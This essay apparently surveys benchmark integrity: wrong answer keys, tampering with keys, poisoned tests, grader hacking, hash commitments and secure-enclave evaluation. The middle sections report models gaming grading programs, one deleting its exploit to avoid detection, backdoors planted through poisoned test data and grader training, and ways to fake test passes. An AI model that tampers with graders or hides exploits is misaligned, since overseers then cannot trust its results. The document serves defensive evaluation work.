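Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and their size may explain why people missed them. A small slip is easy to overlook in an argument that is broadly right. Few reviewers would have solved a whole problem from scratch, because a typical one takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days. By 2026 the best models could solve many of these problems independently, and they could attempt all 350.

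According to the newsletter, rankings stayed similar but all scores rose. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 51.7% for that model on the uncorrected Tiers 1–3. On the corrected Tier 4, which is supposed to be much harder, GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI and Epoch may have run the model differently, but that is unlikely to explain why it did so much better on the harder problems.

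The errors had also misled Epoch about what models could do. In October 2025 it counted the Tiers 1–3 problems that any model had solved in any attempt, and got 165 out of 290, or 57%. It guessed that the total would stay below 70% even with further attempts, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. Only about 57% of those problems now appear to be free of errors. The two figures match partly by coincidence, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem, and the models of 2025 surely failed some sound ones. Still, much of what looked like a limit on the models was probably due to errors in the answer key. The comparisons between problems that OpenAI could and couldn't see also used the old version, so they may be off if one group had more errors than the other.

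Correcting errors in a benchmark can change how models rank on it. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems on which top models score over 90%. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* cites an error rate of up to 5%, or 88 questions, from ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the questions were revised and second afterwards. A 5% error rate is large enough to decide the order of the leading models when they are only a few points apart.

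### Looking where models agree with each other

An auditor can start an AI-assisted review by giving the test to several strong models and looking for questions on which they agree with each other but not with the answer key. If models made mistakes independently, such agreement would nearly prove the key wrong. For example, if twelve models each got 10% of questions wrong and spread their mistakes evenly over three wrong options, the chance of all twelve choosing the same wrong option on a given question would be 3 × (1/30)¹², which is practically zero.

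Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to look for wrong answer keys in MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their preprint, dated 1 December 2026. They ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of those 69 keys wrong. Yue and Vance examined the other 35 and found 29 more wrong keys, with six cases left unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models were right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different answer from the models.

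One question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes away from net exports.

So on MMLU, when the models unanimously rejected a key, they were nearly always right, but they missed most of the errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions that Yue and Vance used. The twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of those, which would have left the other 51, or 60%, in the test. Automatic signals based on the probabilities that models give to each option also miss many errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) checked several of these signals against expert labels, and the signals found between two and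 four of nine known flaws. Nine is a very small sample, but these results don't support calling a key clean because the models did not flag it.

The method is also less reliable on harder questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the key for 612 medical questions, including 107 that all twelve tested models had missed. It saw only the question, the options and the key, and had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined its 136 objections and upheld 125. At least eight models had chosen the same answer on 94 of the 107 missed questions. The reviewers rejected the key in 59 of those cases, and the second reviewer preferred the models' answer in only 45.

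Most of the flaws were also less clear-cut than a wrong answer key. The four leading models had disagreed on 445 questions, and the reviewers kept 60 objections to these. They judged only 4 keys wrong and 2 outdated, called 39 questions ambiguous or flawed, and said that 15 had a second answer that was just as defensible. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

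These limits exist because models do not make mistakes independently. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both disagreed with the key about an image, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% expected by chance. Wrong keys may explain some of this overlap, but probably not all of it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question from small models. On three medical tests, 13–22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on MedXpertQA, the hardest test, 79% were. Stronger models would do better, but an auditor who wants a difficult test will need questions near the limit of the models' ability, where their agreement is least informative.

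### When shared errors become the key

Errors in the answer key are most dangerous when models help to write or correct it. If several models give the same wrong answer, an auditor who trusts their consensus may write it into the key. The audit then marks every model that gives that answer correct, and marks a better model wrong for giving the right one. Checking for disagreement between the models and the key won't expose the error, because they now agree.

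Models do share false beliefs of this kind. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines texts whose mistakes the publisher later corrected. The researchers wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected versions and put them to five models. More than half of the replies matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) matched the mistaken version. On three questions, all five models gave the mistaken answer. One of these was about an EU regulation on plastics that touch food. The models answered that a certain test was optional, as in the original text, but the correction had made it mandatory. If those models had reviewed an answer key based on the corrected law, all five would have rejected a correct answer.

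Telling a model to be sceptical doesn't solve this. In *Unanimously Wrong*, instructing models to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them evidence retrieved against their answers worked better, but they still abandoned only 14–27% of the wrong answers, along with 3–6% of the correct ones. These results are a reason for caution about the medical audit, in which models did the reviewing, although its second reviewer had the more specific job of defending a published answer.

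Models can also flag errors that don't exist, which wastes reviewers' time. A widely shared post in November 2026 said that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped identify 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of these were the AI's own mistakes, which human experts spotted quickly. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few papers he knew. In one case, Claude had objected to a claim that simulations match observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and that Claude's correction relied on a calibration the field generally avoids. A few examples can't establish how many of the 872 are false, but they show why an AI's flag alone shouldn't change an answer key.

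The experts who check flagged questions have to work independently of the models. They should answer each question before they see the key or any model's answer, so that the models' results determine which questions are examined but don't influence the experts' answers. They should then compare their answer with a source outside the models, such as the corrected law, a measurement or a full proof. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did a simple version of this with four statistics exams. The researchers checked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the key, by hand, against the original exam materials. They confirmed that the key was wrong on two questions. The other questions they checked were difficult, or relied on an image or another question that the model couldn't see. If the researchers had adopted the models' answers instead, they would have added errors to a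 mostly correct key.

Experts also need to check questions on which the models *agree* with the key, because both may have made the same error. A random sample is enough. If experts independently answer 300 such questions and find no errors in the key, the true error rate among all such questions is probably below 1%. By November 2026 the best score on FrontierMath's corrected Tier 4 was 100%, so errors are unlikely to remain there unless the model and the key share them.

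Some disputes will remain unresolved after all of this, as six of the 69 did in Yue and Vance's study. An auditor should leave those questions out of the score until someone can settle them, even if many models agree on the answer.

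## Protecting the answers from being changed

Once experts have settled the answers, the custodian has to make sure the audit uses them unaltered. Changing a few answers can reverse a result. Suppose model A gets 815 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 800. Someone who has seen both models' outputs finds 8 questions that A got right and B got wrong, and changes the key to B's answers. Each change takes a point from A and gives one to B, so B now wins by 808 to 807.

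A spot check would probably miss this. If a reviewer re-examines 50 questions chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the eight is

$$1 - \prod_{i=0}^{7}\frac{950-i}{1000-i} \approx 0.34$$

or about a third. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check more than 300 questions, and would also have to recognise the altered answer as wrong. Comparing the whole file with a fingerprint of the original always shows the change, and a computer can do it in a moment.

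Where people's votes serve as ground truth, even fewer changes can alter the result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two replies they prefer. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the most influential votes and found that removing two of them, 0.003% of the total, changed the top model. They didn't forge any votes, but they cite other research in which a few hundred fake votes were enough to change the top of the ranking.

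### Ways to alter an answer key

A dishonest contributor can submit a wrong answer before a clean copy exists to compare it with. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes chose the worst output to sabotage the models. The contractor was doing training work, but suppliers such as Mercor also provide people to write tests.

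Careless contributors who pass off a model's answers as their own are probably a bigger problem. Cox found that several people working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this, including at least one who admitted it. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers said they had seen model-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% said so. They usually noticed a machine-like style or suspiciously fast work, but the paper's literature review concludes that reliable detection isn't yet feasible. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

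An answer key copied from a model's output favours that model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested a milder version of this with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a model's suggested label before choosing their own. Those who saw the suggestions moved strongly towards them. In some categories, models scored up to 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, against these annotators' labels than against labels from people who had worked unaided.

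Asking a second expert to answer independently doesn't help if both experts consult the same model. An auditor can have people write the most important answers in a supervised session without internet access. It can also mix in a few questions that popular models get wrong and look for contributors who repeat the models' mistakes.

After the answer key is finished, an insider with write access can edit it directly. So can an intruder who takes over the account that hosts it. Hugging Face, where many people download test sets, has already had an intrusion. Some attackers don't need to break in. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can buy an expired web address that once belonged to a dataset, and people who follow the old link may then download whatever the new owner puts there.

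Well-documented cases of someone deliberately changing the answer key to an AI audit are hard to find. Such tampering may be rare, or it may go unnoticed, since an auditor that keeps no fingerprint of the original answers would have little chance of detecting a change.

### Experiments with poisoned tests

Research on poisoning shows that a corrupted test can damage models as well as their scores. Developers often train on the practice data that comes with a test, or on new examples based on its questions. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, altered between 2% and 10% of such data to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a certain feature. For example, in a test that asks whether tweets are positive, neutral or negative, they relabelled positive and neutral tweets about AI as negative.

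They trained two small models on three tests in five scenarios. In all 30 combinations, the model's test score went up, which would encourage a developer to use the data, and the backdoor worked on 82–100% of new inputs. It still worked at least 90% of the time when the developer trained only on rewritten test questions and removed those that stayed too close to the originals. If the poisoned labels are also in the answer key, the audit counts the model's biased answers as correct.

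Two standard filters for poisoned data caught almost nothing. One looks for unnatural text, and with false alarms limited to 5%, it found 2.8% of the poisoned items in one test and none in the other two. The poisoned items looked more natural than the clean ones, so a filter that flags unusually natural text might do better. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once. The attack was much weaker when models were trained to prefer one reply to another, and the backdoor then worked at most 30% of the time.

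In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tried a similar attack on coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools to improve their test scores. Their poisoned tasks asked for programs that fetch web pages. Every test server had an untrusted security certificate, so only a program that skipped the certificate check could pass. An agent called Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions that led it to skip the check on ordinary tasks too, which would leave users' connections open to interception. The contamination often persisted after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

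The attack worked on another agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, only after the researchers had changed one of its internal prompts, and they dropped several other vulnerabilities after early trials. Both studies are laboratory demonstrations, and neither reports a real attack. But experts who check answers one at a time could easily approve the certificate tasks, because they contain no plain factual errors, such as a wrong date.

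### Tampering with the grader

An attacker can tamper with the grading instead of the answer key. Models sometimes do this during real evaluations without being told to cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluator METR, which saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet game the scoring in more than 30% of runs. Their methods included inspecting the grading program and replacing parts of it while it ran. In a case Anthropic documented, a model deleted its exploit afterwards to avoid detection.

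Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI system that looks for ways to score highly on tests without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular tests of AI agents, and got near-perfect scores on nine of the tests without solving any tasks. For example, in SWE-bench, the family of coding tests that includes SWE-bench Verified, the grader accepts results from the same environment where the model's code runs, so a model can add a file that rewrites every result as a pass.

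The main remedy is to grade the work somewhere the model can't reach. The auditor copies only the finished work to a clean machine and runs the grader there. Repairs can also be partly automated. On four tests without fatal design flaws, BenchJack alternated between attacking and repairing, and the share of tasks it could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. It fully repaired two of the tests within three rounds. But BenchJack was also the attacker in these trials, so a stronger model may find holes it missed.

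The wording of a reply can also affect the score it gets from a grader that is a language model. The reply might contain instructions addressed to the grader, or just be written in a style that the grader scores more highly. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes a program that learns which style a particular grader favors and rewrites replies in that style without changing their meaning. It succeeded more than 65% of the time and raised scores by one or two points on a nine-point scale.

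Someone can also corrupt a model grader while it is being built. Tong and colleagues inserted a trigger word into 1% of a grader's training examples and gave those examples top marks. They then trained a second model to use the word in its replies, which tripled the score the grader gave it. When they poisoned 10% of the training data for a grader that screens for toxic prompts, it passed most of the toxic ones. The attacker must influence both the grader and the model under test, which would be hard for an outsider, but a developer that uses one of its own models to grade another already controls both. Averaging the poisoned grader's internal weights with those of another grader almost removed the backdoor.

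These attacks on model graders are also research demonstrations. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found 45 studies on the security of model graders and concluded that the weaknesses are significant. Until better defences exist, an auditor can use a second grader from a different developer, in addition to the human checks that any model grader needs.

### Locking the key, step by step

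The basic tool against later changes is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Publishing the hash of an answer key is called a *commitment*, because if the custodian later changes the key, its hash will no longer match the published one.

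*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, publishes a hash of the values in its 1,200 test items so that changes can be detected. Further hashes cover the wording and the grader in each released version. An auditor needs to hash all of these, since a looser marking rule can change a score as much as a new answer can. The auditor also has to set the order and format of the file before hashing it, because even an extra space changes the hash.

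The custodian should publish the hash before any model takes the test. In the eight-question example, the attacker had to know which questions A got right and B got wrong, and nobody knows that until both models have answered. The hash also has to be stored where the attacker can't edit it. An insider who controls both the answer key and the web page that displays its hash can replace both, so the custodian should send copies of the hash to the developers and other outsiders.

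A single hash covers the whole file, so an outsider can't check one answer against it without seeing all the others. Hashing each item separately solves this but creates a new problem. A developer that knows a multiple-choice question could hash it with each of the four possible answers and see which hash matches. The custodian prevents this by adding a *salt*, a long random string that is different for each item and stays secret:

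$$c_i = H(i \,\|\, q_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, s_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $i$ is the item's number, $q_i$ is the question, $y_i$ is the answer, $s_i$ is the salt, and $\|$ means joining them together. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the random salt hides the contents, and that the custodian can't change them because it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash.

Instead of publishing all 1,000 of these commitments, the custodian can combine them in a *Merkle tree* and publish a single hash, called the *root*. With four items, the computer hashes $c_1$ and $c_2$ together, hashes $c_3$ and $c_4$ together, and then hashes the two results to get the root. To open item 3, the custodian reveals its question, answer and salt, along with $c_4$ and the combined hash of $c_1$ and $c_2$. Anyone can then recalculate the root and compare it with the published one, without learning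 the other three answers. *PrivaDE* (2025) sets out the general procedure, in which opening one of $n$ items takes $\log_2 n$ extra hashes, rounded up, or ten for a 1,000-question test.

If a developer disputes its mark on question 412, the custodian can reveal that item alone and show that the answer has not changed since before the audit, while keeping the other 999 secret. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025) describes a similar method for lists of software components, which lets a supplier hide some entries while making any change to the rest detectable.

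Commitments work only if someone compares them with the key the grader uses. A dishonest custodian could publish the hash of a correct key, then grade with an altered one. If outsiders may open only 50 random items, they again have a one-in-three chance of catching the eight changes. Someone independent therefore has to hash the complete key at the time of grading. Attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence of which software is running, could make this possible without showing anyone the answers.

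A hash doesn't identify who published it, so an intruder could post an altered answer key with a matching new hash. A *digital signature* prevents this. The custodian signs the root, version number and date with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *MemMark* (2026) uses a signed root to protect logs of an AI agent's decisions. The secret key should be kept on a different system from the test, or a single break-in could expose both.

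The audit report should then give the exact version of the test and its hash, so that readers can identify the file that was used. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) also attaches to every reported number the hash of the record that produced it. For a model grader, the record should include the prompt, the rubric and the grader's replies. An auditor can hash the weights of an open model, but not those of a model that runs on a company's servers, and the company might update that model without changing its name.

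Answer keys need corrections, so some changes have to be possible. One person should propose each change, another should approve it, and both should sign it. This prevents any single insider from altering the key, although two people could still collude. The approver should see the old answer, the new answer and the evidence, but not which models would benefit.

Every approved change goes into the test's provenance record, with the date and both names. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can delete or rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain of hashes. If the details would reveal answers, the record's public version can show only the commitments. The custodian should re-mark saved outputs with both versions of the answer key and publish both scores.

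In the eight-question example, an accurate record would list eight corrections that all helped B and hurt A. If corrections were equally likely to favour either model, that would happen about once in 256 times, so readers would have good reason to ask for the evidence behind the corrections.

### Whether a blockchain helps

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, apply commitments to model graders' scores rather than to an answer key. They worry that a grader may favour a model when given the model's name. The grader therefore scores an anonymous reply first, hashes the score with a secret salt, and records the hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers can maintain together. The protocol then reveals the model's name. The grader submits its score and salt, and a program on the blockchain checks that they match the hash. Without the salt, anyone could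 work out the score from the hash by trying every possible score.

Their evidence for the bias is weak. They put 58 questions to three models and had seven models grade the replies, with and without names. Across all the factual and all the subjective questions, they compared 36 pairings of a grader with a model. Three showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about two. Some narrower groups of questions showed larger effects, but each had very few replies.

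The protocol stops a grader from changing its score after the model's name is revealed, but it can't prove that the grader didn't already know the name. Whoever runs the test could tell the grader privately beforehand, and Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that a grader might recognise a model by its style.

It is also unclear what the blockchain adds. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, puts only the Merkle roots on the blockchain and keeps the data elsewhere. An answer key would work the same way, so the blockchain would hold only a short hash that a custodian could also print in a newspaper. It wouldn't store the answers, keep them secret or check them. Pardasani and Singh ran their demonstration on Anvil, a program that developers use to simulate a blockchain on their own computers. One person controls such a ledger and can restart it with a different history, so it is weaker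 evidence than a dated hash held by several other organisations.

On a large public blockchain, nobody could easily backdate an entry, and everyone would see the same record. A program on it could also accept just one commitment per audit, which would stop a custodian from committing to several answer keys and later revealing whichever it liked. *SciCheck* (2026) uses a blockchain to choose spot checks. The scientist first commits to a record of a training run, and the hash of the next block then determines which parts to inspect, so nobody can prepare only those parts. But an agreed public lottery draw could also choose the sample, and an official register could limit each audit to one commitment. For most audits, a signed and dated hash that rival organisations also keep is enough. A blockchain is worth considering when the parties can't agree on anyone to hold the record.

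### What a commitment can't show

A commitment proves that an answer key is unchanged, but it can't show that the key was right. If a poisoned answer gets past the reviewers, it becomes part of the official record, and every later check will confirm that it hasn't changed.

| What happens | Does comparison with the commitment reveal it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor submits a wrong or copied answer before the commitment | No | Independent answers from experts who work without a model |
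| An insider edits the key later | Yes | Two-person approval |
| An intruder replaces the hosted file | Yes, if the original hash is stored elsewhere | A signature, with the signing key on another system |
| Someone changes the marking rule | Only if the commitment covers the grader | Exact version numbers in the audit report |
| The model under test rewrites its own result | No | Marking on a separate, clean machine |
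| A model grader has a backdoor from its training | No | A second grader and human re-marking |

FrontierMath shows that an unaltered file can still contain many errors. If Epoch AI had committed to the answers when it launched each part of the test, the hashes would have shown that nobody had tampered with them, even though about four in ten of the problems contained errors. A custodian should therefore commit to a key only after experts have checked it, and make clear that later corrections are welcome. Otherwise it may be tempted to leave a known mistake in place to keep the hash matching.

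## Running the test without giving it away

Once the answer key is correct and secure, the custodian still has to give the model the questions, which usually means sending them to the developer's servers. The custodian could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but most developers won't share a model's *weights*, the billions of learned numbers that make it work. A rival could use them to run the model itself, and a criminal could try to remove the model's safeguards with further training.

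The table lists five arrangements, roughly from weakest to strongest. An *API* is the interface that other people's programs use to send requests to a model.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the answer key | Who holds the weights | What the evaluator relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Evaluator and developer | Evaluator | Developer | The developer's standard terms |
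| API with a no-logging contract | Evaluator, and the developer while it processes them | Evaluator | Developer | The developer's promise and its security |
| Scoring on the evaluator's server | Evaluator and whoever runs the model | Evaluator, even when other people run the test | Developer | For the questions, the same as with an API |
| Transfer of weights | Evaluator | Evaluator | Both | Its own security |
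| Secure enclave | Evaluator | Evaluator | Developer | The chip makers and the software in the enclave |

The order is only rough because the arrangements protect different things. Transferring the weights protects the test best, but it leaves the developer with all the risk.

### Ordinary access and promises not to log

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a question on its way to an API, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can answer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the model's owner therefore receives the test in plain text. The auditor keeps the answer key, but that often protects little once the developer has the questions, especially in an audit of refusals, where the prompts are most of what needs to stay secret.

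A test can leak without anyone being dishonest. If a company stores requests to investigate faults, another team may later train on them. Trask and colleagues cite no case of a developer training on a private test received through its API, so the risk may be small. But an outsider would struggle to detect such a case, and a custodian can't make a question secret again after a leak.

The usual remedy is a contract with *zero data retention*, under which the company doesn't routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such measures have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. That may well be true, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it.

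*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested promises of this kind in 2026 by planting secrets in about two million prompts and sending them to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login details for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone used either one, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used some of the secrets, often even though Dragos had selected zero data retention.

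Dragos had reached some of these hosts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many of them. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 of the model connections it offers, in some cases only as a precaution. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that the company is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing its providers.

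The three breaches were at hosting companies. They matter to auditors who use a separate host to keep questions away from a model's developer, as Epoch AI did with DeepSeek-V3.2, because someone can then steal the test from the host as well. The breaches don't show that the leading developers' own APIs leak.

An auditor could also plant secrets, such as login details, in a few decoy prompts sent alongside the real test. This would catch a thief who tries the login details, but not a developer that quietly trains on the prompts. The auditor should ask what happens to prompts that a safety filter flags, since they may make up almost all of a test about weapons or self-harm.

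### Keeping the answers on the evaluator's server

Sometimes the evaluator wants other people, including the developers, to run its test. Sending them the whole package would give away the answer key, so the evaluator can keep the key on its own server, send out only the questions, and mark the replies.

Researchers have organised tests this way for years, usually with custom software for each one. *DEP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard. A program on the user's side fetches the questions from the evaluator's server, passes them to the model and returns the replies. The server marks the replies and sends back a score, so the correct answers and the marking code never leave it. By February 2026 the project had adapted more than 60 tests to the standard. In a trial with eight people, setting up an adapted test took three minutes on average, compared with 45 minutes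 for writing a script from scratch.

Peng and colleagues call this "leak-proof evaluation", but at most it keeps the answers from leaking. The questions still reach the model and whoever runs it. How much that matters depends on the test. Hiding the answers protects a lot of work in research-level mathematics, where a specialist may need days to solve one problem, but very little in a list of harmful prompts. A user who submits many sets of replies may also be able to infer answers from the scores. The system can't yet test *agents*, models that carry out tasks with outside tools, on tasks that involve complex interactions.

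### Handing over the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so an evaluator can download the model and test it on a machine nobody else controls. This hardly ever happens with closed models. Trask and colleagues say that some evaluators get direct access to weights for work such as studying a model's internal activity, but these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as employees. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep a test secret.

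Developers have reasonable grounds for refusing to share their model weights. The weights are worth a great deal of money, and a small non-profit would have to guard them against thieves, possibly including governments. Even weaker forms of access are slow to arrange. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that outside studies typically need long legal agreements, a secure physical site or tight limits on what researchers may ask, and sometimes all three.

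Negotiations usually focus on the developer's secrets, but the evaluator has secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that effective audits have to protect both, and that existing methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator's.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave can let both sides keep their secrets. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that takes two numbers, prints the name of the richer person, deletes everything and stops. If they can run it on a computer that nobody can look into, and can confirm that the computer is running only that program, they can both safely type in their balances. In a *double-blind evaluation*, one side supplies a model and the other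 supplies a test, instead of bank balances.

The protection starts during manufacture, when the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If those secrets leak, the rest of the scheme fails.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key, which it uses to encrypt the enclave's memory and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A technician at the cloud company who removed the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data.

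Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the questions to the developer, so both sides need to know exactly what is running. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing control to it, a process called *measurement*. The chip then signs the list of hashes, and the signed list is the attestation.

A hash means little to someone who doesn't know which software it belongs to. The software should therefore be open source and produce an identical file whenever anyone builds it, so that an outsider can build it and compare the hashes. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, such as the chip's control code, which the manufacturer keeps secret. The evaluator has to trust the manufacturer for those layers, as it already did by accepting the manufacturer's signature.

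Before sending any questions, the evaluator gives the enclave a random number to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The evaluator encrypts the connection with that key to make sure the questions go to this enclave and not to another machine. The evaluator sends the questions only if the attestation's signature is valid and every hash matches its expected value.

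The two sides still have to approve each other's code, which is harder than in the millionaires' case because the code may be secret. A developer may not want to show how its model is built. Trask and colleagues let the developer black out parts of its code, provided a checking program confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions do things like add two tables of numbers, and none can send data anywhere. The evaluator can hide parts of its marking method in the same way. The two sides can exchange a fake model and fake questions beforehand to check that their programs work together.

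Nothing runs until both sides have approved. The enclave then puts the questions to the model, releases the results to whichever side the agreement names, and shuts down. One side has to rent the machine, but the only extra power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.

### From five rows of data to a commercial model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, the open-source software for these approvals, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's tests. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running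 the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret prompts. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, so no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its staff then judged. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts, written to draw out content that is harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights,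 and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

For the AILuminate test, the enclave ran on one rented Google Cloud machine with Intel's memory encryption and a single NVIDIA H100, a graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues give the computing overhead as less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and wasn't measured in the pilot.

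They also don't report the model's scores or the number of prompts, so the pilot can't show whether secrecy changed the result. But a large developer and two outside evaluators were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave, which nobody had managed to arrange in 2024.

### What the evaluators had to take on trust

Isaac and colleagues write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the model and the test both stay private. The technical paper supports a weaker claim, because it lists three gaps in the checks.

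Gemini's code relies on Google's own versions of some functions, and rewriting it to use only open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. As a result, some of the code could not be inspected and was not limited to the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. But the approved list is meant to stop hidden code from copying the questions out, and here it covered only part of the code.

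Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. They can check that the enclave's hash matches the one Google published, but they can't confirm that the operating system was built from its public source code.

Finally, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave that was meant to hide the evaluators' questions from Google. A dishonest Google could in principle have altered the operating system and approved the altered version, perhaps without help from Intel or NVIDIA. Nothing suggests that it did. The arrangement still protects the prompts much better than an ordinary API, because stealing them would have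 taken deliberate, elaborate fraud, and they would be far less likely to leak into a training set by accident.

Running the test with a cloud company that doesn't own the model would remove much of this overlap. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, although Microsoft also helped to verify that enclave. Developers may dislike putting their weights on a competitor's machines, but enclaves are designed to protect data from the machine's owner.

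Commercial services have shown how enclaves can fail. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) examines companies that run models in enclaves so that customers don't have to trust them with their prompts. One of them, Phala, was apparently among the three that OpenRouter removed. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. At another company, NEAR AI, the enclave worked as designed, but an administrator's control in the software inside it had no password, and a second bug let an attacker reach that control and run malicious code. Volunteers had noted the missing password as early as August, but they missed the two further weaknesses that the attacker used in November.

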